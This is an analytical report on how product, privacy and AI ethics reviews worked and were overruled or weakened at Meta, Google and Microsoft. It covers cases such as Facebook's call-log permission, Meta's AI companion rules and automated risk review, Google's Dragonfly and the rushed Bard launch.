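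Meta's compliance lists could contain less information about products that reviewers successfully blocked than about products launched despite a rejection. The order requires a description of each reviewed product "that was ultimately implemented". A product that reviewers rejected and the company abandoned might therefore appear without a description, or not at all if Meta reads the clause narrowly. A product launched despite a rejection would have to appear with its description and the word "rejected", or something like it, beside its name.

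The order also requires Facebook to keep each record for only five years, so it would have allowed the company to discard the earliest reviews starting in late 2025, but the unfinished court case gives Meta a good reason to keep them.

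## What internal documents show about review at Meta

Some of Meta's internal emails, meeting notes and messages have become public through a British parliamentary committee, lawsuits by American states, and leaks to reporters. They often show who made a decision and what reasons people gave at the time, which the FTC's redacted findings mostly don't. The public hasn't seen Meta's quarterly lists of privacy decisions.

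### The call-log permission

In early 2015 Facebook's growth team, which worked on increasing use of the service, wanted the company's Android app to collect users' call and text histories. Among other things, the data would improve friend suggestions. On February 4, Michael LeBeau, a product manager for Facebook's Bluetooth beacons, wrote to colleagues about the plan. The exchange included Yul Kwon, who was then the deputy chief privacy officer, according to The Intercept (2018). A UK parliamentary committee released the emails in December 2018 (The Christian Science Monitor, *UK releases documents showing potential abuses by Facebook*).

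LeBeau described two separate requests for consent in the email, which Daily Dot quotes at length. The update would include the "read call log" permission, so Android would show a dialog that users had to accept. Facebook would then show its own screen inviting users to opt in to continuous uploading of their call and text history. LeBeau called this "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective" but expected the growth team to "charge ahead and do it". According to Gizmodo, he particularly feared that a screenshot of the "scary Android permissions screen" would become a meme.

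A later email in the exchange described a way to avoid that screen. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the growth team had found that if the app asked only for call-log access, users could click to upgrade. Facebook could then upgrade them "without subjecting them to an Android permissions dialog at all", as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF.

LeBeau had raised a publicity risk, and the workaround dealt with it by making the request less visible. That made the privacy problem worse, because users would get one warning instead of two. The change would not have satisfied a reviewer who objected to the data collection itself.

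The email exchange resembles an advisory review. The privacy office was part of it, and LeBeau wrote as though the growth team could go ahead whatever he thought. Nobody refused the feature in the passages that reporters quoted, so this was not an override. However, a formal review that left other records may have run alongside these informal emails.

Facebook had already denied the main accusation before the emails came out. In March 2018, some users found detailed call and text logs in data they had downloaded from the company. Facebook's *Fact Check* (2018) replied that people had "to expressly agree to use this feature". After Parliament released the emails, Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) repeated that the feature was opt-in and that the company asked permission before enabling it.

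The emails partly support Facebook, because LeBeau's account of the plan includes an opt-in screen inside the app, so EFF's description of a plan to "coerce" users seems too strong. But Facebook's denial doesn't establish what people saw in 2015. Facebook published an example screen that mentioned continuous uploading. According to a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer as *Facebook logged SMS texts and phone calls without explicitly notifying users*, that screen dated from 2016, a year after the feature appeared. Facebook had used different screens before then.

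Under the 2020 FTC order, a team with the same plan might have to record why it had rejected a more visible prompt.

### The cosmetic-surgery filters

In 2019 Instagram staff were discussing whether to lift a temporary ban on photo filters that imitate the effects of plastic surgery. Lawyers showed some of the staff's emails in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over claims that social media had harmed a young woman's mental health. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep the ban while the company gathered more data, but Zuckerberg lifted it.

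Accounts differ on what Zuckerberg reversed. More than 30 states alleged in a lawsuit that he had "vetoed" a proposal to ban the filters (Fortune, 2023). Fortune's account of his deposition described a decision to lift a temporary ban (Fortune, 2026). The second version is probably more accurate, since it fits the 2019 emails. It is also slightly worse for Meta, because lifting a ban removes a protection that users already have.

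Zuckerberg gave his reasons in the deposition, which jurors in a separate New Mexico case saw in early 2026. He said that he cared a lot about not restricting how people express themselves and had not found "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful". At the Los Angeles trial, he said it would have been "going too far" to tell people they couldn't make the filters, and added that Meta had never created any of its own, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes his testimony that Meta let people use the filters but chose not to recommend them.

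The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that Meta had plenty of evidence. He told the court that Meta had consulted 18 outside experts about the filters and that all 18 had raised concerns (Education Week, 2026). Raising a concern is weaker than finding harm, and Lanier was characterising the experts' views for a jury. Still, Meta had picked these experts, and it is unusual for 18 experts to agree.

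Zuckerberg and his staff disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The three teams wanted more data before lifting the ban, while he wanted clear evidence of harm before keeping it. When there is little evidence, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Microsoft's rules required the team that wanted to ship to show it had met the requirements. Zuckerberg put the burden on the people who wanted to wait, and they could not observe how the filters affected Instagram's users while the ban was in force.

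This is the clearest case in the documents of a senior person overruling staff whose job was to consider harm. It may not have been a formal override, because those teams expressed a preference and probably couldn't block anything. They also got part of what they wanted, since a filter that Instagram doesn't recommend presumably reaches fewer teenagers.

### The rules for AI companions

In 2025 reporters obtained an internal policy document that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. They write that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta changed the rules after several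 news outlets reported on its chatbots' sexual conversations with minors.

On this account, the reviewers saw the rules and approved them, and nobody overruled or excluded them. A gate can fail this way even with enough staff, enough time and full power to refuse, and the company's records would still show a completed review. Some approvers may not have considered that particular line, because people who sign off on a policy may read only the part that concerns them. If so, their signatures provided less assurance than they appeared to.

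Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, made public in January 2026, cover an earlier stage. They show that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). A longer excerpt of the report, in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, quotes a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg believed that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", present its position in terms of "choice and non-censorship", and let adults have "racier" conversations.

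Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users. Zuckerberg had also said that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romantic purposes. Stone's reply narrows the accusation, because Zuckerberg did not approve sexually explicit chatbots for children and some of the rules he wanted to loosen concerned adults.

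But the safety staff had warned about what the chatbots were capable of, and a rule against explicit conversations with minors helps only if the chatbots follow it. Stone's reply also leaves out romance that isn't explicit. In March 2024, employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18, according to the copy of the Reuters report on LexisNexis.

In the same messages, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry picking documents", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

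The phrase "Mark decision" is weak evidence about Zuckerberg himself, because it is one employee's report of what the AI group's leaders said he had decided. He may have heard the safety staff's case and rejected it, or the leaders may have used his name to end an argument. Either way, citing him seems to have settled the dispute. If a chief executive's name can do that, the team with easier access to him has an advantage in every escalation, and at Meta in 2024 that team was unlikely to be the safety staff.

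In October 2025, Meta announced that it would add parental controls for AI companions early the next year (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). The announcement came about 19 months after the messages, and after much bad publicity. The parental controls that staff had asked for were evidently workable.

### Face recognition and a faster review

The filters and companions were disputes about individual products. Documents about Meta's smart glasses also show a change in the review process itself.

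Meta considered putting face recognition in its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea over technical problems and ethical concerns. It later revived the plan and called it Name Tag, according to The New York Times' *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). The wearer would look at someone and get information about that person from Meta's AI assistant. The company was considering whether to limit this to people the wearer knew on a Meta service or to include strangers with public accounts.

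In a document from May 2025, staff in the hardware division acknowledged the feature's "safety and privacy risks". They also wrote that Meta would launch it in "a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. As with the call logs, staff had identified a risk and were considering how to reduce the reaction to it. The document also included a more sympathetic plan to release the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind.

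The Times also saw an internal post about a January 2025 change to the privacy review required by Meta's FTC settlement. The change gave privacy teams less influence over product releases and set new limits on how long a review could take. EMARKETER relays a February 2025 report by The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches.

Some of Meta's risk reviewers asked whether the company would still comply with the settlement. Andie Millan, a director of risk review in the hardware division, told them she believed the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," she said, according to a recording that the Times obtained.

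This is good evidence that review at Meta weakened. Millan ran risk reviews and was speaking to her own staff, with no obvious reason to exaggerate. But her remark is only second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted, and a company can push the bounds of an agreement without breaking it. Since the order doesn't require blocking reviews, Meta may well be free to reduce its privacy teams' influence.

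The documents don't show that the new process approved or even considered face recognition. Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had already put substantial portions of the system into the glasses' companion app. Meta had never switched the feature on, and it removed the code after the report. Reviewers may have treated the dormant code as preparation for a later launch. But if a company can install most of a feature on people's phones before anyone asks for approval, reviewers at the final stage have to stop a nearly finished feature.

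### The 2025 automation plan

A bigger change followed in the spring of 2025. In March, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the company was "empowering product teams". He was referring to a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). Meta expanded the new system through April and May.

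Previously, human risk assessors had to approve a product or feature before it could go out to billions of users. Under the plan, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but not by default. According to NPR, the product team decides whether a project gets human review.

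Under the new process, the team building the hypothetical contact-list feature states in the questionnaire that the feature reads contacts to suggest friends. The system immediately returns two requirements, which are to ask users for consent and to delete the uploaded data on request. The team builds both, confirms that it has done so and launches. The old objection, that the feature also collects the phone numbers of people who never signed up, may never come up if the questionnaire has no question about those people and no existing requirement covers them.

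Meta's plan has the product team both describe its product and check whether it meets the requirements. Microsoft also relied on the product team to describe its product honestly, but a security advisor did the final check. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

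A former executive told NPR that Meta is creating higher risks if the process means "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". A questionnaire can list a requirement, but it can't replace the opposition of a reviewer who is willing to argue with a vice president. The executive spoke anonymously, before anyone had seen the system's results.

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. The FTC order covers even minor changes, and most changes at a company of Meta's size must be minor, so the 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, and that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it.

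But the documents NPR saw show that Meta was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Those areas include the filters and the companions. Meta's statement could still be accurate if it automated only the minor decisions within each area. Under the plan, separating those from the serious ones would depend heavily on the product team's answers to the questionnaire.

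The plan made an exception for the European Union, where Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for users and products. EMARKETER attributes this to European requirements for company oversight. The exception suggests that legal requirements can protect human review, and that Meta didn't read its American order as requiring it.

### Fewer reviewers, and Meta's 2026 account

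In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the teams that did this work. Business Insider first reported the cuts, citing a memo in which Protti told staff that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did" but gave no total. According to a New York Times report cited in The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), more than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

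Protti explained the cuts by saying that standardised, automated checks had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" than individual manual reviews. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* calls this plausible, since Meta grew very quickly in the early 2020s and may have had many untidy procedures to clean up. It also notes that the affected teams seemed to be the ones responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. If the cuts were a mistake, Meta would have trouble reversing them quickly, because the people who left knew why reviewers had refused things in the past.

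*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) reports that Meta had turned its privacy review into a broader "Risk Review" that also covers safety, security and legal requirements. AI fills in forms, finds the relevant rules and scans proposals and code for problems while the team is still building the product. In most cases it does "a first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and serious cases. Protti wanted a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

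The code scanning could be an improvement, because software that checks the code every day is more likely to catch errors like those in Messenger Kids than a person reading a form is.

Protti doesn't say whether the experts double-check every automated decision before launch or a sample afterwards. If they check every decision before launch, Meta has restored much of the human review that the 2025 plan removed, and product teams no longer get an instant answer. If they check a sample afterwards, this is the audit Meta had already mentioned to NPR. His description of manual work as the fallback fits the second reading better.

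Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji object that an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past decisions would repeat past mistakes. This is a good point, though their claim that AI can't identify new kinds of risk at all is too strong. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, senior experts make the critical decisions about new products that existing rules don't cover, and Meta then turns those decisions into reusable requirements. If Meta had handled the rules on romantic conversations with children this way, one bad approval could have become the standard for every later chatbot.

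### How many risky launches could get through

Meta also reports in its update that it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If the system automatically cleared 90% of them, the upper limit in the 2025 plan, it would clear 1,620 a month. If 1% of those should have gone to a person (an invented figure), about 16 risky launches a month, or nearly 200 a year, would reach users without human review.

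An audit might not reveal this quickly. If Meta's auditors picked 5% of the cleared launches at random, they would review 81 a month. Even if they recognised every risky launch they saw, they would find on average fewer than one of the 16 risky ones, and in about 44% of months (0.95 to the power of 16) they would find none. A manager could easily get a clean audit and conclude that the system was working.

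Human reviewers make mistakes too, so the 16 launches should be compared with the number people would have missed. Suppose 5% of all launches, or 90 a month, carry a serious risk. Suppose also that reviewers who check all 1,800 are rushed and miss one risky launch in five, but that when the system handles most of the work, they have more time and miss only one in ten of the risky launches that reach them.

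| Risky launches per month (invented rates) | People review everything | System clears 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 90 | 90 |
| Cleared without a human review | 0 | 16.2 |
| Reviewed by a person but missed | 18 | 7.4 |
| Reach users undetected | 18 | 23.6 |

With these numbers, the automated system is somewhat worse. It would be better if it wrongly cleared fewer than about 0.6% of the launches it approved, since it would then let through fewer than 10 a month. So automating most reviews could make Meta's products safer, as Protti says it does, but only if the sorting is very accurate.

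An error rate of 1% also understates the risk. The 16 risky launches that were cleared made up 1% of cleared launches but 18% of all risky ones. The rate could rise as product teams learn which questionnaire answers get instant approval. Meta has published the number of reviews but not the number of mistakes. It could measure the error rate by sending a random sample of cleared launches to experts who don't know what the system decided, and then publish the results.

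### Who chose the documents

Meta has complained of cherry-picking, and it is right about how these documents were selected. A British committee accusing Facebook of abusing its position released the call-log emails. Lawyers suing Meta chose the messages about filters and companions. Employees who disliked the automation plan probably had more reason to show it to NPR than those who liked it.

Selective release is a bigger problem for some claims than for others. One genuine email is enough to show that in February 2015 a Facebook manager foresaw a public backlash over call logs. The documents are also better evidence of what people knew than later testimony, because the writers didn't yet know how things would turn out. But an email released without the reply to it can mislead readers about why a decision was made. Stone's response on the AI companions was useful because he pointed to limits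 that Zuckerberg had set in the same documents. Meta has the rest of the files and could provide such context more often, though its lawyers may prefer not to release more internal emails.

The documents contain very little about ordinary reviews. Meta conducts 1,800 reviews a month, and hardly any can involve Zuckerberg. The filters and the companions reached him because people inside the company were already arguing about them.

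## What insiders told reporters about vetoes at Google and Microsoft

Most of what the public knows about vetoes at Google comes from current and former staff who talked to reporters. Some described launches that went ahead over reviewers' objections, and others described products that Google held back. Internal documents are little help when people avoid writing things down. Google's leaders considered one project so sensitive that they often discussed it only aloud and took no notes at high-level meetings, according to two people who worked on it.

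### The privacy review of Dragonfly

The secretive project was Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China. Google designed the app to link people's searches to their phone numbers and track their location. In February 2017, executives told staff that it would rely on a Chinese partner company with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai, where the authorities could easily access the search records.

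Yonatan Zunger had been at Google for 14 years and had taken on the privacy review that January. He told The Intercept he had warned the project's managers that people could face interrogation or detention for looking up banned information. Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, didn't think this was a reason to change course, according to Zunger and three colleagues who spoke anonymously.

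Six to eight people from the privacy and security teams worked on the review. They planned to check whether the system could keep out hackers, including government hackers, whether users would control their own data, and whether users might accidentally reveal things about themselves. These are routine questions, similar to those a reviewer would ask about the hypothetical contact-list feature. Zunger recalled Beaumont answering, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger thought Beaumont wanted a pro forma review in which the reviewers deferred to his idea of the product.

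The team still wrote its report, which ran to more than a dozen pages. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to operate as part of its policing system. In Europe or North America, Google can fight a government's demand in court, refuse to build surveillance tools, or tell users what may happen to their data. The reviewers thought all of this would be difficult or impossible in China.

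Because a product team can't change a country's legal system the way it can fix a security bug before the release date, the reviewers could offer little except a refusal or a very different product. Zunger said that Dragonfly as then specified was "not something I could sign off on in good conscience".

Zunger intended to present the report to chief executive Sundar Pichai and other leaders at a meeting that, after repeated postponements, took place in late June 2017. The reviewers missed this meeting, and Zunger believed somebody had left them out deliberately. By then he had decided to take a job at a startup, and he doesn't know what happened to the report after he left.

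### How secrecy blocked escalation

A reviewer who meets this kind of resistance would normally escalate, but the Dragonfly teams were told not to discuss the project with Pichai, with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, or with Kent Walker, the legal chief. Zunger said managers also discouraged the teams from communicating with each other except through Beaumont's staff, even on technical questions. According to three sources, some people heard they would lose their jobs if they broke the confidentiality rules.

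*Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018) estimates that about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees had worked on Dragonfly. A reviewer therefore couldn't ask most colleagues whether an objection was reasonable, let alone get their support.

Escalating to Pichai might have achieved nothing, since he strongly backed a return to China. Brin was a better prospect, because he had pushed Google to leave the country in 2010 over censorship. He told employees in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it. But three sources said Beaumont had told the project's staff that Brin had met Chinese officials and wanted to re-enter the market. Two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position. The staff had only a manager's word for what Brin wanted, and they weren't allowed to ask him. Managers at Meta similarly ended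 an argument about parental controls by citing a "Mark decision".

Google disputed this account on the day it appeared. Google (2018) stated that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, that its privacy reviews were "non-negotiable", and that Dragonfly had never reached the final review that every launch requires. Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy who had worked on the project, tweeted, "I saw no sidelining whatsoever" (quoted in *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*, a CNET article carried by MacSurfer). Caesar Sengupta, a vice president, also denied any sidelining but, as Gallagher points out, didn't mention that he had helped lead Dragonfly.

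Adkins's denial carries more weight than Sengupta's, because she worked on the reviewers' side and gave her name. But she was describing her own experience, and she didn't explain in her tweet why the reviewers missed the June meeting. She may have dealt with different people.

Google is right about the final review, since it never launched Dragonfly, but a product can bypass review while a company is still building it. By July 2018 the head of search was telling engineers to have Dragonfly ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", and staff were aiming for a launch between January and April 2019. Any final review would have taken place after the product was finished and had the chief executive's support.

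### How the project ended

The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter objecting to the project's secrecy and demanding an ethics review structure that included employee representatives, according to Human Rights Watch (2018).

In September, two months before Zunger went on the record, Jack Poulson, a scientist who had resigned over the project, wrote to senators about "a catastrophic failure of the internal privacy review process". He wrote that one of the reviewers had called the process "actively subverted" (The Intercept (2018)). Poulson recounted in The Intercept (2018) that Google's chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, told senators he was "not clear on the contours" of the project's scope. If Enright meant that literally, he had only a vague idea of a product that his staff had to review.

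The reviewers eventually stopped Dragonfly's engineers from using search records from 265.com, a Chinese web directory Google owned, though they did not block the launch itself. The engineers had run those searches through Google's own engine and checked which of the resulting sites China blocked, to build a blacklist of thousands of sites. Google's rules required privacy staff to review this kind of analysis, but the privacy team learned of it from the press, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*.

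Members of the team confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data. The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from places such as Malaysia and the United States instead, but these were too different for them to tune the results properly. Two sources said this had effectively ended the work. MeriTalk reported that Google would neither confirm nor deny their account and referred to Pichai's testimony that the company had no plans to launch.

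The privacy team got more power from controlling the data than from its report. Dragonfly's managers could ignore a dozen pages of objections, but they needed search data to tune the search engine. Still, the reviewers could act only because they had learned what was going on from a journalist's published story. The project also faced other obstacles. Employees were protesting, senators and the vice president had condemned it, and a trade war was slowing Google's talks with Beijing.

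In March 2019, some employees found signs that work was continuing on the code for Dragonfly, Google's censored Chinese search engine (The Intercept, 2019), while Google maintained that nobody was working on it. That July, a Google executive told a Senate hearing, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly" (Harding, 2019).

### Business that Google and Microsoft refused or restricted

In September 2020, a financial company wanted Google's cloud division to build an AI system for deciding whom to lend to. Google expected such systems to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers discussed the idea for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October, according to a Reuters report that Euronews published as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Because the system would have learned from past data, the committee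 feared it would repeat past discrimination.

The committee then barred every deal involving creditworthiness until somebody solved that problem. It told the sales team that Google hoped to offer such products someday. This is a good example of a veto that held, because Google lost a paying customer and the ban applied to later deals too. The veto was also fairly easy to make, since Google hadn't built the system or announced a date, and no team stood to lose months of work.

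A more senior panel at Google, made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, blocked new services for reading emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Google had been selling a service since 2015 that sorted photos of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. A cloud ethics committee put that service under review in 2021 but did not block it.

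Microsoft's main case concerned software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could help people who had lost their speech, but also produce fake recordings of politicians. The company's Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, said the panel eventually allowed a full release in February 2021, with conditions. The speaker's consent must be verified, and a team with specially trained staff must approve each purchase.

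The second condition adds another gate after launch that every customer must pass. This suits a product whose danger depends mostly on who uses it, provided that the staff approving purchases are free to turn customers away.

Euronews also reported that, early in the pandemic, IBM's ethics board refused a client's request to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board thought manual checks would suffice and be less intrusive. Six months later, IBM announced it was leaving the face-recognition business.

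All these accounts came from the companies' own ethics chiefs. American and European authorities were drafting AI rules at the time, and the companies wanted those rules to be flexible, so they had good reason to show that their committees worked and no reason to mention a bad product that a committee had approved. The credit-scoring refusal is the best supported, because Reuters quoted the written policy the committee sent to staff.

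Who sat on these panels may also help explain why their decisions held. Zunger's team had to persuade executives, whereas the panel on emotion reading was mostly executives, whom few people could overrule. The drawback is that such a panel will probably see the business much as the rest of management does.

### The chatbots Google would not release

Google's most important refusal concerned a chatbot that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, began as a side project and called Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of AI model behind ChatGPT, joined him later, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. From about 2020 they asked Google to let outside researchers try it, to build it into Google Assistant, and to offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI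 and gave Microsoft an opening*.

Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's Meena chatbot until 2020, said the company's leaders had rejected even a limited release because the chatbot didn't meet Google's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Google adopted these principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drones. A Google spokesman confirmed that Meena had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years".

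The vague "various reasons" may well be accurate, because executives also worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, earned in 2022. They remembered Tay, the chatbot Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler. A cautious reviewer and a cautious advertising executive would both have kept Meena private, so the refusal shows little about what would happen if they disagreed.

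### How Bard launched

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave the advertising executives a reason to want a chatbot too. In December Google's leaders declared a "code red". The company proposed a "green lane" that would shorten its assessments of potential harm, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). At Meta, ordinary employees added to the pressure by circulating memos that urged the company to approve AI products faster.

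Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) is the main account of what followed. Its reporters interviewed 18 current and former workers and read internal documents. Jen Gennai, who founded the Responsible Innovation team that checked products against the AI Principles, had explained to Reuters in 2021 why Google was holding back emotion-reading technology. In December 2022, she told her team that it might have to compromise to speed up releases.

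Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready. Child safety still required 100%. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not need 99% and that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". The public doesn't know how Google calculated these scores, but if a score is the share of tests a product passes, lowering the requirement from 99% to 80 or 85% would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

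Accepting lower fairness scores weakened the gate before anyone had reviewed Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. The change may have been reasonable, since a chatbot that passes every possible fairness test may never exist. But Gennai cited a lack of time and offered no new evidence that lower scores were safe.

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023 and promised a wide release within weeks. One employee who tried it beforehand called it "a pathological liar", and another said its scuba diving advice could result in serious injury or death. That month, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch."

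In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and that Google shouldn't release it yet. Gennai overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards as an "experiment".

Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and escalated it to senior leaders in product, research and business. The leaders then "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

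In both accounts, more senior people overrode the reviewers by launching a product the reviewers had found unready. The accounts differ on who made that decision. If Gennai is right, the escalation worked roughly as it should, and the leaders knew at least as much about the dangers as her reviewers did. But none of the deciders she listed had preventing harm as their main job, and Google had already told the public that Bard was coming.

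A former senior employee later gave a harsher version in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. This person said the reviewers had called Bard unsafe and Gennai had edited their responses before passing them to her superiors. Gennai defended her decision, saying that Bard was a preview and that review steps for demonstrations weren't typical. Google dismissed the story as the old claims of one former employee.

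The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults as long as the company called it an experiment. If that label also reduces the review a product needs, as in Gennai's defence, teams have an obvious incentive to use it, even though it wouldn't have made bad advice about scuba diving any safer.

Google's leaders may still have been right to launch Bard. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg published its article about a month after the launch, too soon to show whether the reviewers' fears had been justified.

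### Who had to ask for a review

Bard got an ethics review, but two employees told Bloomberg that these reviews were almost entirely voluntary at Google. The exceptions were research papers, the cloud division's deals and products, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Privacy and security reviews were separate. A team that expected a difficult ethics review could often legitimately avoid it by not requesting one.

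Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes a stricter system, in which the company conducts AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects. It had done more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before. This account and Bloomberg's could both be true, since Bloomberg's article appeared in April and Google may have tightened the rule later in the year. Google didn't publish how many products it refused. In the one example it described in detail, Google approved tools for generating realistic pictures of people, with filters and other safeguards.

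At 500 a year, the reviewers were finishing about two reviews every working day. The former employee in the Fox Business story said that requests arrived through an ordinary online form, with no deadlines or alerts, and often went to people with no technical background. The former employee also said that reviewers could ask a team to run tests but the team could refuse, and that promotion at Google depended on launching products. One person's complaints are thin evidence about a whole system, but these were specific enough for Google to rebut point by point, and its printed statement gave only a general denial.

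Staff also had reasons not to object. Workers told Bloomberg that the people responsible for the ethics of new products had instructions not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. One former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness so persistently that it affected a performance review.

### What became of the team

Gennai left her role suddenly in January 2024, according to a summary of a WIRED report on the news site OODA Loop. About 90% of her team moved to trust and safety (Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*). Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but didn't give details.

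Google also moved other responsible-AI teams into DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google's *Building for our AI future*). In August 2026 it decided to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

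They have reason to worry about both, though DeepMind was hardly neutral. Reviewers there could see the models early but worked for an organisation that wanted to release them. In global affairs, they'll be further from the people rushing to finish a model and may hear about its problems later. Their new colleagues must also persuade governments that Google's products are safe.

Google's review process has become more formal, at least by the company's account. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes executives with expertise in responsible AI examining the test results and remaining risks, then deciding whether to launch. As described, the review is blocking, because nothing launches until they decide. Google (2026) also describes expert reviews of its AI launches. Neither document reports how many launches were refused.

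A company can change its review standards as well as its reviewers. The principles that Gennai's team applied in 2023 listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. By 2025 Google was describing its updated principles as centred on "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative partnership". It no longer has the earlier ban, which leaves reviewers little basis for blocking those uses. In April 2026 Google made a deal letting the US military use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)).

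Microsoft made cuts too, eliminating an AI ethics team in March 2023, the month Bard launched, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). The panel that restricted its voice software may still have been in place.

### What the chatbot veto achieved

Google kept its chatbot from the public for about three years, from the first paper on Meena in 2020 to the launch of Bard. Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer, who had built it, to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found Character.AI. By the end of 2022, anyone could talk to their new chatbots, which imitated famous people and fictional types. "We got frustrated at Google because we couldn't launch LaMDA," Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, recalled in a podcast quoted by ITPro.

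In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring both men back and get a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, according to Quartz (2026). Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Less than two years later he left again, this time for OpenAI (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*).

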